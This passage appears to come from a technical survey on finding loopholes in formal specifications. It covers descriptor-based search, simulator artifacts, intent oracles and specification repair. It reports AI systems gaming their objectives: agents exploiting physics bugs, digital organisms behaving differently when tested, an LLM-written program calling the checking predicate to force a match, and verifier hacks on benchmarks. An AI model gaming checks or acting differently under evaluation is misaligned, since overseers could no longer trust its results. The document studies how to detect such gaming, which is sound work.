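The main objection to all these methods is that someone has to choose the descriptors, and the search treats behaviors as different only if their descriptors differ. On the cleaning robot's grid, a robot that disables its off switch and then scrubs the floor looks the same as one that just scrubs the floor. An author who forgot about the off switch when writing φ will probably forget it again when choosing descriptors.

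Fuchs and colleagues ran into this problem. They described each strategy by the type and position of the shot, and their program at first recorded a strategy only when the player shot the puck. It therefore missed the strategies of some players that had learned to score without shooting.

More descriptors would help, but the number of cells grows exponentially. With ten bands each, two descriptors give 100 cells and six give a million. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations*, avoid this by dividing the space into a fixed number of regions, however many descriptors there are. Fioravanzo and Iacca, in *MAP-Elites for Constrained Optimization*, use constraints as descriptors. For the robot, one axis could be how often *dirt_seen* occurs, which would separate policies that satisfy φ vacuously from those that see dirt and clean it. Both methods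 are still limited to what the author thought to measure.

The usual reply is to have the program learn the descriptors. In *AutoQD* (2025), Hedayatian and Nikolaidis start from a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Pr(S_t = s, A_t = a).

The sum runs over time steps t, and γ is the discount factor. Under standard assumptions, two different policies have different occupancy measures, so the measures preserve every difference in behavior. The program converts each measure into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar measures. It then reduces the lists to a few descriptors that capture most of the variation among the policies in the archive, giving more weight to better policies. It updates these descriptors as the archive grows.

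Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared this method with hand-made descriptors and four other approaches on six simulated movement tasks. To check that the learned descriptors hadn't simply made the test easier, they placed every method's policies in a grid built from the hand-made descriptors and added up the returns. The learned descriptors gave the highest total on all six tasks, even though the search had never used the hand-made ones. For a four-legged robot, the total was about twice as high.

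A second measure that considered only diversity gave a different result on two tasks. For a two-legged walker, the learned descriptors put too much weight on the feet, and the search missed gaits in which the robot lifted its legs fully. Hand-made descriptors did better on this task. For a running robot, the search found many ways of slowly sliding forward, and another method with learned descriptors found slightly more variety. The researchers used only three random seeds per task, and none of the tasks involved looking for loopholes.

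Learned descriptors may also fail to capture small but important differences. If a simulator tracks a hundred variables and only one records whether the off switch works, two robots that differ only in that variable will have nearly identical descriptors. If the simulator doesn't model the switch, their descriptors will be identical.

Some methods avoid a fixed grid. *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* (Le Tolguenec, Rachelson and colleagues, 2022) rewards policies for producing events that a neural network predicts badly. Its method uses no behavior descriptor and outperformed MAP-Elites on maze and robot-control tasks. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by text similarity.

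The engineer can also sort the results after the search. *ProbeAgent* (2026) collected 1,244 failures by language-model agents in 347 generated environments, then produced 536 descriptions of what had gone wrong. One describes an agent that treated handing a customer over to a human as completing the task. Such descriptions can reveal a category nobody had thought of, which the engineer can add as a descriptor for the next search.

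## Telling specification errors from simulator errors

Some behaviors that a search finds may work only in the simulator. A gamer optimizes against φ, the simulated physics and the labeling function together, and an error in any of them can produce a surprising success. If the cleaning robot sinks through the floor, where it sees no dirt, it satisfies G(dirt_seen → F clean) because the physics is wrong. If a software fault reports *clean* above a dirty floor, the labels are wrong. If the robot covers its lens, the physics and labels are correct, and the error is in φ.

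The gamer maximizes the probability of satisfying φ under a simulated transition function p̂ and a coded labeling function L̂. A behavior it finds is a loophole in φ only if it still satisfies φ under the real dynamics p and the designer's intended labels L, and the author would reject it.

### Physics errors in earlier searches

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases in which evolutionary searches exploited simulators. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim, and some reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. The simulator used Euler's method, which calculates each new position and velocity from the current ones.

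A limb on a frictionless spring shows why twitching can gain energy in a simulator. If the limb swings at angular frequency ω and the time step is h, each step of Euler's method multiplies its energy by 1 + (hω)², although the true energy is constant. With h = 0.01 seconds and ω = 10 radians per second, the energy grows by 1 percent per step and reaches 2.7 times its starting value after a second. At ω = 20, it reaches about 50 times its starting value. With a time step of 0.001 seconds, the energy at ω = 10 reaches only 1.1 times its starting value after a second.

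Other exploits in the collection came from simulator errors. Cheney's simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, so evolution produced tiny creatures that sank into the ground between steps and were carried along by the force that pushed them out. Feldt evolved a controller to brake landing aircraft, and it applied forces so large that the stored number rolled over to zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing.

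The hide-and-seek agents in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) exploited both the physics and the rules of their game. The seekers earned reward for seeing the hiders, and the hiders for staying out of sight. After 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because agents could propel themselves without touching the ground, and a box they gripped moved with them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two more exploits. Hiders pushed ramps through the outer wall by hitting a corner at the right angle, and in an early version without boundaries, they picked up a wall and kept running away behind it.

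Surfing and pushing ramps through walls depend on errors in the simulator's physics. Running away would work in any large enough field, so the error there was a missing rule about where the game takes place. Dharna's team discusses all three as weaknesses of the environment, but notes that these are hard to separate clearly from flawed rewards because the environment and the reward together define the task.

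### A procedure for attributing a find

An engineer can narrow down the cause with five tests, starting with the cheapest.

| Test | If the behavior no longer satisfies φ | If it still does |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the recorded run exactly | The recording is incomplete or the simulator has uncontrolled randomness | Compare each label with the simulator's own record of the state |
| Use a smaller time step | A numerical error is likely | The physics may be wrong in a way that doesn't depend on the step |
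| Vary friction, masses, delays and starting positions slightly | The behavior depends on a narrow coincidence | The behavior is robust, but it may be a robust artifact |
| Run it in a second simulator | Check whether an honest policy fails there too | A bug in one engine is unlikely, but both may omit the same thing |
| Run it on hardware, if that is safe | The real machine can't do it, or the controller needs adjusting | It is a loophole if the labels are right and the author rejects it |

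Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, show how much care the early tests need. They audited benchmarks in which simulated robots handle objects. In one task, a robot put a can in a basket, and the can shot out at up to 22 meters per second. The physics engine, PhysX, had reported that the can overlapped a thin wall by about two centimeters, although the two weren't touching, and then removed the overlap in a single step.

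Their tool replays an episode from the beginning, because PhysX can't restore a saved state exactly once objects are in contact. It then reruns the episode with one setting changed. Changing the setting from the start can alter outcomes unrelated to the artifact, so the tool can instead make the change 0.1 seconds before the artifact and confirm that the two runs are identical until then.

Sometimes an ejected can landed back in the basket, and the benchmark counted the episode as a success. Across five tasks, 19 successful episodes by one policy contained an artifact. When the researchers limited how fast the engine could push the overlapping objects apart, 10 of the 19 became failures. The other nine still succeeded, so an artifact in a run doesn't prove that the run's success depended on it. As a control, the researchers applied the same limit to 133 episodes without artifacts, and no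 outcome changed.

Similar forms of two of the tests would not have exposed this artifact. The researchers placed the can in 300 slightly different positions, and the engine threw it out in 91 percent of them. Giving the solver more iterations, which should make it more accurate, only lowered the figure to 90 percent and nearly doubled the can's speed. A second engine, MuJoCo, did expose the problem. It removes overlaps gradually, and it threw the can out from the same starting positions only 5 percent of the time.

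### When an honest policy fails in the second simulator

Failure in a second simulator is weak evidence by itself. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained simulated humanoids to copy recorded motions and tested each policy in four simulators. The table gives each policy's success rates.

| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
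| IsaacGym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |

These policies were trying to do the task, and most of them still failed outside the simulator they were trained in. *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) reports a similar drop, to below 20 percent, when one method for taking objects from people was moved from the Bullet engine to Isaac Gym. If the cleaning robot's trick fails in a second simulator, the engineer should therefore also test a policy that cleans as intended there. If that policy succeeds, the trick probably exploited the first simulator. If both fail, the engineer learns little about the trick.

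In that case, the engineer can let both policies adapt. *SimEX* (2026) used an independently built simulator as a stand-in for a physical robot. Control programs developed in the original simulator had success rates near zero in the second one, but improved sharply after a single trial and one repair. A policy that exploits a loophole may need a similar adjustment, since a robot that learned to cover its lens in one simulator may reach slightly too far in another.

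The comparison should also change only one thing. In *PhySA* (2026), some conditions changed only the physics engine, but others also changed the robot's body, so those can't show which change mattered. *UniLab* (2026) tests policies trained in each of two simulators in the other, and scores each policy with the reward definition from its training simulator. A gaming search should likewise keep φ and the definitions of its propositions fixed.

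Testing on hardware gives the most direct evidence about a particular machine, but *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that policies exploiting modeling errors can endanger the robot and people nearby. A low-force trial with a dummy in place of a person is safer. In *The Open Ant* (2026), simulated policies earned high rewards by rapidly jittering a robot's feet, but the physical robot couldn't reproduce the motion.

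A behavior that succeeds on one machine may still depend on a quirk of that machine. Lehman's collection includes a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a real chip to distinguish two signals. The circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. Trying a behavior on a second copy of the robot would help to detect this kind of dependence.

A physics error can also point to a real loophole in the specification. A robot that escapes a dirty room by passing through the wall reveals a simulator bug, but it also suggests that leaving the room satisfies φ. Before discarding the result, the engineer should check whether the robot could leave by the door.

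### Wasted searches and hidden loopholes

Simulator artifacts use up computing time and can keep real loopholes out of the results. If the robot's arm occasionally misses the lens, sinking through the floor satisfies φ more reliably than covering the lens does, so an optimizer will keep only the sinking robot. MAP-Elites will do the same if both behaviors fall in the same cell.

Fixing one artifact may lead to the next. In another case from Lehman and colleagues, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put every atom at the same point. They patched their energy model, but the search found an arrangement that violated a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

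Automatic detection reduces manual review but doesn't eliminate it. Zhou's team found that people judged 37 of 40 flagged events in the can task physically implausible, but on two other benchmarks, fewer than a third of the checked flags were real artifacts.

Missing detail causes the opposite problem, because a gamer can't find a loophole that the simulator can't represent. If the simulated robot's lens is always clear, training can't lead the robot to cover it. The four-state model at the start has almost no physics, but it reveals the loophole because it includes the action of covering the lens. A highly realistic model of wheels and brushes might omit that action and miss the loophole.

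A simulator can also let a gamer find a behavior without showing the harm it would do. *Into My Arms* (2026) trained a robot to move people and objects, for example from a bed to a wheelchair. The wheelchair was immovable in simulation, and some policies pushed hard against it to help with placement. A real chair would have tipped over. If φ required only that the person end up in the chair, the simulated run would look like a success. It would give no reason to add a rule against tipping, and every simulated run would satisfy such a rule anyway.

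Simulators learned from data can have gaps of this kind when the data contain no failures. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators built from 10,000 recorded rows of walking with no falls. Policies trained in the single-network versions fell in at most one of 512 imagined episodes, but in all 80 episodes of a physics test. An engineer checking the rule G ¬fallen in the learned simulator would have seen almost no violations.

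### Randomized dynamics and multiple simulators

A common remedy is to vary the physics during training, so that a policy can't rely on one exact value of friction or mass. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), a policy trained this way succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in a second simulator and on a real excavator. A version that randomized only parameters irrelevant to the task stayed below 20 percent. So randomization can help intended behavior transfer, but the experiment didn't measure whether it removes behaviors that exploit simulator errors while keeping those that exploit specification errors.

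Randomizing parameters also leaves the simulator's equations unchanged. Surfing on a box would still work at many values of friction and mass, because the agent could still push itself without touching the ground. Lei and colleagues make the same point about contact solvers and other built-in choices, and propose training in several simulators at once. Their three-simulator policy succeeded in 56.4 percent of tests in MuJoCo, which wasn't used to train it. That was far above the 3.6 percent for the policy trained only in IsaacSim, but only modestly above the 50 percent for the one trained in IsaacGym. Their theoretical argument assumes that some mixture of the simulators is closer to reality than any single one, but mixing them won't restore a part of the world that they all omit.

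Testing in several simulators can make a real loophole look like a simulator bug. Suppose the gamer's reward is its average success across three simulators, only one of which has a movable lens cover. Covering the lens then scores about one-third, the same as a trick that exploits a bug in one engine. If the engineer requires success in every simulator, the search will discard both. Behaviors that succeed in only one simulator are therefore worth inspecting before the engineer rejects them.

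The extra simulators also take work to prepare. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein and Masetty (2026) point out that measurements used to tune one simulator may not carry over to another, which can lock a team into its original choice. They also argue that constraints meant to make a simulation realistic can impede exploration, which a search for unusual behavior needs.

### Penalizing implausible motion

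Another remedy is to reduce the reward for motion that looks physically unlikely, such as rapid jittering. The danger is that the gamer then optimizes the penalty as well. A robotic fish provides the closest evidence, although the experiment wasn't a search for loopholes. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, used a simple fluid model in which

v = A × 2πf and thrust ∝ v²,

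where A is the amplitude of the tail's stroke, f is its frequency and v is its speed. A stroke one-quarter as large and four times as fast produces the same thrust. Without constraints, the policy learned a small, fast flutter, although the researchers had fitted the fluid model mainly to slower motion.

Limiting the motor's speed didn't prevent the flutter, because the policy could reduce the amplitude and raise the frequency. A filter that smoothed the motor commands pushed the policy toward still higher frequencies. With the filter, 93 percent of the power in the tail's motion was in the tested frequency range when the fish swam forward, but only 68 percent when its gait reversed. A penalty on large tail movements would favor the flutter.

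The researchers instead had the policy set the parameters of a rhythm generator with a fixed maximum frequency. This put 97 percent of the power in the tested range, compared with 44 percent for the unconstrained policy. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the policies had trained with different fluid and motor models. They also didn't run the unconstrained policy on the real fish, so nobody knows whether the flutter would have failed. A hard limit like this keeps a search for specification gaming where the physics is trustworthy, but it also prevents the search from finding real loopholes outside the limit.

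A system that games its specification can also learn to behave differently during a check. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria tested each mutant digital organism in isolation and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test inputs and stop reproducing in response. When Ofria randomized the inputs, some organisms only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up reproduction, which gave them a chance of passing the test and reproducing faster afterward.

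Strange-looking motion may also be valid. One six-legged robot in the collection learned to walk on its elbows with its feet in the air, a solution its designers had thought impossible. *DeVI* (2026) explains that objects can appear to overlap even when the simulator has resolved their contact correctly, because simulators often calculate contact using simpler shapes than the ones they display. Plausibility scores are therefore safer to use for deciding which finds to examine first than as part of the gamer's reward.

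### Patching the simulator

Patching works best when the engineer has found the cause of an artifact. Zhou and colleagues traced the flying can to a fixed threshold in the collision code, which caused errors with small pieces of thin walls. With a smaller threshold, one policy's success rate on the five container tasks rose from 89 to 98 percent, and the number of episodes with artifacts fell from 12 to 0. The policy's results on 39 other tasks hardly changed.

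A blunter patch, which limited how fast objects could separate throughout every episode, did more damage, cutting the same policy's success rate on one task from 90 to 50 percent. The limit had changed the task along with the artifact. After any patch, the engineer should rerun honest policies and previously confirmed loopholes, since a patch that stops either from working may have removed more than the artifact.

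*Physical AI* (2026) notes that the time step, collision shapes, solver tolerance and contact softness determine which artifacts an optimizer can find, and recommends checking for these artifacts before generating a large dataset. The same applies before a long search for specification gaming. A short run with a simple objective, such as moving as fast as possible, could expose some of the physics exploits that are easiest to find before the engineer runs the full search on φ.

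## Deciding which satisfying behaviors are unwanted

A behavior that satisfies φ on the real machine is a loophole only if the specification's author would reject it. It takes longer to judge the robot that blocks its camera and scrubs from a stored map than to judge the covered lens, which takes only a moment. A search can return hundreds of cases to judge.

### The oracle problem

If a program could decide, for any behavior, whether the author would accept it, an engineer could add the program to φ as a condition, and no loopholes would remain. Any real intent oracle must therefore be incomplete, too slow or expensive to use on every behavior, or dependent on information that the finished system won't have, such as the simulator's record of the floor.

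Software testers face a version of this difficulty called the test-oracle problem, which Barr and colleagues surveyed in 2015. A tester can generate millions of inputs but needs some way to tell whether each output is right. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that the user is the only oracle for a specification, and points out that even the expected output of a single test formalizes a little of the user's intent. This helps somewhat, because the person who wrote φ can't list every acceptable behavior but may be able to judge one when shown it.

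Engineers use several substitutes for a complete oracle.

| Substitute | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewing behaviors | Time, and a display of everything that matters | People overlook failures and tend to approve |
| A reference solution | A trusted program or a set of correct outputs | It treats the reference's bugs and arbitrary choices as requirements |
| A second formalization | Someone to write it independently | Both versions may omit the same condition |
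| A question about one behavior | Candidate specifications that treat the behavior differently | A wrong answer eliminates the right candidate |
| A model as judge | A description of the task and a record of the run | It raises many false alarms when loopholes are rare, and its misses are hard to count |

### What people get wrong

People are poor at judging a specification by reading it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 adults a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a specification in signal temporal logic for the blue team's movements. Blue wins by bringing a flag back to its home region while avoiding red players, who never move. Participants had to choose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the specification wins, no plan can satisfy it, or some plan can satisfy it and still lose. A plan of the last kind is a loophole.

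Each participant judged 30 cases from a pool of 60 and got 13.6 right on average, or 45 percent. Half the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent. Translating the formulas into English or into decision trees made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the result. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 most familiar with them were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

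Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but made mistakes on most of those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A search for specification gaming does almost the reverse, because it looks for behaviors that satisfy the specification but violate its intent.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested whether working through examples would help people. They recruited 55 people for a similar game and had two of their three groups produce runs before answering. To call a specification valid, these participants had to supply three runs that satisfied it and won. To call it invalid, they had to supply one that satisfied it and lost, which meant searching by hand for a way to game the specification. For one of the two groups, software rejected any run that violated the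 specification.

The extra work raised the time people spent from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy. The two groups that did it scored 66 and 67 percent, and the control group scored 62. These scores aren't comparable with Siu's 45 percent, because participants had two possible answers instead of three. In the group without the software check, 34 percent of the submitted runs didn't satisfy the specification.

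When that group judged a specification with a loophole, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with runs that satisfied the specification. Participants could find three winning runs and still miss the losing one. One participant described the better approach of imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find such edge cases automatically and show them to people.

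Neither study measured how well people judge a bad behavior once they see it. The closest evidence comes from a study of finite traces by Greenman and colleagues, in which respondents decided whether a given trace satisfied a formula, described formulas in English, and wrote formulas from English descriptions. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Group | Matching a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
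|---|---|---|---|
| 18 students who had studied finite-trace logic | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 respondents from the 2023 symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students with no lecture on temporal logic | 27% | 48% | 66% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so the rows aren't directly comparable, but in every group people did best with a concrete trace. The earlier survey by Greenman and colleagues found a similar gap between reading and writing. The 29 researchers it surveyed got 15 percent of their descriptions and 28 percent of their formulas wrong.

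A gaming search therefore gives people a form of the question that they can probably answer better, although deciding whether anyone wants a behavior differs from matching a trace to a formula. The display also matters, since 13 responses showed confusion about the notation when Greenman's team first presented traces as plain text. A video of the run is safer than a list of labels, which may leave out what makes the behavior unwanted.

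Experts can also approve weak program contracts. Lahiri describes a Dafny contract that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements common to two arrays. Expert reviewers labeled the contract "strong", but returning an empty list satisfies it, as it does the similar contract that MutDafny exposed.

### Reference solutions

An automated check caught this mistake using known input-output pairs. Like the specification-testing proofs in IronSpec, it tests whether a contract accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones, which this check creates by altering the correct ones. Lahiri reports that it found three mislabeled contracts and two inconsistent ones that the human labelers had missed. When several outputs are acceptable, an altered output may still be correct, so the check measures the share of altered outputs that a contract rejects and doesn't require it to reject them all.

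*SpecRL* gets the correct outputs by running a finished program. In its main example, the program returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. Comparing a contract with these outputs measures how closely the contract fits the program, but the program may differ from what the contract's author wanted. An author who doesn't care what happens with an empty array would accept 0 as readily as −1, yet 0 counts as an error because the program returns −1. If a bug makes the program return a wrong output, the correct output counts as an error. The method also assumes that the program always returns the same output for the same input, which excludes most robots.

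Checking against a single reference solution can also miss that a specification is too strong. When Zhong and colleagues hardened the KernelBench verifier, they used a reference solution to check that honest work still passed. That solution never called the standard function for submitting custom code, so it kept passing after the repairs blocked that function. By the end, none of 99 honest attempts by two models passed, compared with more than 90 percent at the start.

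### A second formalization

If there is no reference solution, someone else can formalize the same description independently, producing a second version, φ′. Any behavior that satisfies φ ∧ ¬φ′ is a possible loophole in φ, and a solver can search for one directly. Behaviors that satisfy φ′ but not φ suggest that φ is too strong.

The drawback is that two versions may differ for many reasons. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) measured how often language models agree when they formalize the same text. The texts were numerical eligibility criteria, such as age limits, from 96 clinical trials.

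1. A model called the Specifier reads the criteria literally and extracts the conditions, which become a Dafny predicate.
2. A model called the Implementer reads the same text for its clinical meaning and writes a program that decides who is eligible. It receives the names and types of the predicate's variables but not the thresholds.
3. Dafny checks whether the program and the predicate give the same answer for every possible patient.

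When they don't, Maji compares the two sets of conditions. A contradiction means the models set incompatible thresholds for the same variable. A coverage gap means one model included conditions the other missed, without contradiction.

| Specifier | Implementer | Agreement | Coverage gap | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
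| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

Even two copies of the same model disagreed on about four in ten texts. The newer pair did worse, mostly through contradictions. Agreement was also lower for longer criteria. When the same model filled both roles, it fell from 79 percent for texts with one to three conditions to 15 percent for texts with eight or more.

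Some of this disagreement may come from the instructions, which always had the Specifier read literally and the Implementer look for the clinical meaning. For the same reason, the drop from 53.0 to 14.3 percent when the two GPT-4.1 models swapped roles doesn't measure ability alone. Maji also had no correct answers to compare with, so the study can't show which model was right in any given case. These results mean that an engineer who compares a draft specification with a second version will have plenty of differences to review, many of which may be errors in the second version.

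Agreement can be misleading too. In a preliminary version of the experiment, 50 of 52 programs verified at the first attempt, but both models had received the same list of facts already extracted from the text, so they had almost no opportunity to disagree.

Maji also checked the agreements for gaming by searching each verified program for a direct call to the Specifier's predicate, and found one program with such a call. The program was supposed to work out eligibility from age and body-mass index, but according to its comments, the text gave no numerical thresholds. It called the predicate and returned the result, so its output was bound to match the predicate's. Removing this case lowered agreement for that pair from 14.3 to 13.2 percent. The search looks only for the predicate's name, so it would miss a less direct shortcut.

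A separate test with mutated predicates found another meaningless match between two models' outputs. In one trial, the program had verified against a predicate that was impossible to satisfy, so both outputs ruled out every patient.

Independent authors can also overlook the same thing. If the description of the cleaning robot never mentions an off switch, both formalizations will probably omit it, and a robot that disables the switch will then satisfy both.

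### Questions about one behavior

When two candidate specifications differ, the engineer can find a behavior that satisfies one but not the other and ask the author whether it is acceptable. The author doesn't have to read either specification.

*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), for example, contrasts two readings of the temporal operator "until", written x U y. Both require x to hold until y becomes true, but the stricter one also requires x to become false at that moment. The standard meaning doesn't require this, though some students and researchers in Greenman's surveys thought it did. For the robot's rule ¬mopping U sign_out, the stricter reading would require mopping to begin at the same step that the robot puts out the warning sign. The engineer can ask the rule's author whether the robot may put out the sign and wait a moment before mopping. If the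 author says yes, the stricter reading is wrong.

TiCoder, a tool for generating code, automates the choice of question. The user describes a function in English, and a language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, run every test on every candidate and give each test the score

min(a, r) / max(a, r),

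where a is the number of candidates that pass it and r is the number that fail. The tool asks the user about the highest-scoring test, then discards the candidates that conflict with the answer.

The same score would work for behaviors. Suppose an engineer has four candidate cleaning specifications. Two accept covering the lens and two reject it, so covering the lens scores 1. Three accept a ten-minute delay before scrubbing and one rejects it, so the delay scores 1/3. Asking about the lens first makes sense because either answer eliminates two candidates, whereas a question about the delay may eliminate only one.

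Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea with 15 programmers, who had to identify the correct program among five suggestions, four of them buggy. They succeeded in 40 percent of tasks when the tool asked no questions, and in 84 percent when it first asked them to approve or reject two tests. When they had to supply the expected outputs themselves, they succeeded in 64 percent, which was not significantly better than with no questions.

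One task shows why the form of the question matters. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, and the test input was [1, 2, 4, 6]. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 correctly approved it, but half of those who had to supply an answer incorrectly wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have noticed the mistake if the tool had proposed 3. Because Siu's team found that people tend to approve, an engineer would do well to mix acceptable and unacceptable behaviors so that reviewers can't safely approve everything.

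A single wrong answer discards every correct candidate. Someone with a 90 percent chance of answering each question correctly has a 73 percent chance of getting three right, if the errors are independent. Tests with simulated users can hide this problem. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) reports that one to five simulated answers raised the share of correct first suggestions by 22 to 54 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and the number of questions. Real users will sometimes be unsure, so the paper's system, TiCoder, also lets them answer that a test's result is undefined, and then discards no candidates.

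The method can only generate questions about differences among the candidates. If none of the four cleaning specifications mentions the off switch, disabling it will not distinguish them. A gaming search, however, can return a behavior that satisfies every candidate.

### Model judges and rare loopholes

A language model can review far more runs than a person can. In Zhong's June 2026 audit of terminal tasks, a model judge classified 75 percent of the 4,848 passing runs as hacks. The researchers checked the first 49 environments with at least one confirmed hack and found no false positives. If those 49 were a random sample, we could be 95 percent confident that the judge wrongly flagged fewer than about 6 percent of such environments. But the researchers don't report checking the roughly 1,200 runs that the judge classified as honest, so the number of missed hacks is unknown.

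Some cases have no obvious right answer. On KernelBench, Zhong's team counted an attack as successful only if the verifier reported a speedup of at least 12 times. They chose 12 instead of 10 because a few programs with speedups between those values had used less precise arithmetic, which was arguably legitimate. No judge can settle such a case until the specification's author decides how much precision matters.

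A judge that performed well in the audit could still produce mostly false alarms in another search where unwanted behaviors are rare. Suppose a search returns 1,000 behaviors that satisfy the specification, of which 20 are unwanted. If the judge catches 90 percent of the unwanted behaviors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, it will flag 18 unwanted behaviors and 49 acceptable ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
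|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Acceptable | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags are right, or 27 percent, about the same as the yield of useful mutants when Amaral's team inspected the survivors by hand. In general, if a share p of the behaviors is unwanted, and the judge catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of flags that are right is

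sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

If 750 of the 1,000 behaviors were unwanted, the same judge would flag 675 of them and about 12 acceptable ones, so 98 percent of its flags would be correct. Most passing runs in Zhong's audit were probably hacks, because the researchers had told the models to cheat. Such a high share of hacks would make the judge's flags look reliable even if it often mistook honest work for cheating. Beigi's Auditor had a similar advantage, since its test set contained as many exploits as genuine answers.

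Even with 49 false alarms, the judge reduces the number of behaviors a person has to review from 1,000 to 67. To make half the flags right without losing any of the 18, the engineer would have to reduce the share of acceptable behaviors that the judge flags from 5 to 1.8 percent. If the engineer added a second judge with the same error rates and kept only the behaviors that both flagged, about 16 unwanted ones and 2 or 3 acceptable ones would remain. This assumes that the judges make independent mistakes, and they may not. In Lin's study of Lean statements, for example, the two model judges wrongly approved the same 17 statements.

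The two unwanted behaviors that the judge missed are much harder to find. If a person reviewed 100 of the 933 unflagged behaviors at random, they would have only about a 20 percent chance of seeing either one. The engineer can measure misses more directly by planting known loopholes among the behaviors, since nobody has to review those to know they are unwanted.

The judge's misses matter less if the 20 unwanted behaviors are variations on a few loopholes, because the judge needs to flag only one robot with a covered lens for the author to learn about that problem. Misses matter more if the judge consistently overlooks one kind of loophole, because then every example of it may pass. A gamer trained against the judge will look for such a gap, as the learner in the Gaia2 study did, so a different judge should review the behaviors the gamer finds.

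## Repairing the specification after each find

When an author rejects a behavior, they learn that φ must exclude it, but many changes to φ would do that. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, uses a sorting contract to show how easily a change can be too narrow. For the input [3, 2, 4, 2, 1], a contract that requires only ascending order accepts [5, 5, 5, 5, 5]. If the author adds that every output number must appear in the input, [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] still passes. If the author also requires every input number to appear in the output, [1, 2, 3, 4, 4] passes. Each repair excludes the latest bad output but allows a similar one, until the author requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input.

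### The repair loop

A more careful repair goes as follows.

1. The gamer finds a behavior that satisfies φ, and the intent oracle rejects it. The author adds it to a list of rejected behaviors.
2. The author works out why the behavior is unwanted and describes a larger set of behaviors that share the fault.
3. The author changes φ, the labeling function or both to exclude that set.
4. A program checks the new draft against the whole list of rejected behaviors, which must fail, and against a list of approved ones, which must pass. If any gives the wrong result, the author returns to step 2.
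5. The gamer searches the new draft. The loop stops when it finds nothing unwanted within its budget.

*P2Patch* (2026) applies a similar loop to software vulnerabilities. After each patch, an attacking program searches for a different way to trigger the same vulnerability, and every confirmed attack becomes another requirement for the next patch. The end of the loop shows only that the attacker found no new bypass within the budget, so *P2Patch* then measures security with tests that weren't used to build the patch.

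### Origins and termination

The loop comes from counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, a way of completing unfinished programs automatically. Solar-Lezama and four colleagues described its main ideas in 2006, and it was named in 2008. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) gives a one-line example, y = x × ??, where the computer must replace the question marks with a constant so that y always equals x + x. If the only test input so far is 0, any constant works, so the synthesizer might propose 7. A checker then searches for an input on which 7 fails and finds 1, which rules out every constant except 2.

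The method works well when each counterexample eliminates many candidates. For one encryption program, it found more than 1,024 constants after examining 600 candidates. But Solar-Lezama gives a case where it fails badly: finding a constant ?? that makes x ≠ y + ?? true for all x and y. No such constant exists, but each counterexample rules out just one candidate, so with 32-bit numbers the loop could take more than four billion rounds to eliminate them all.

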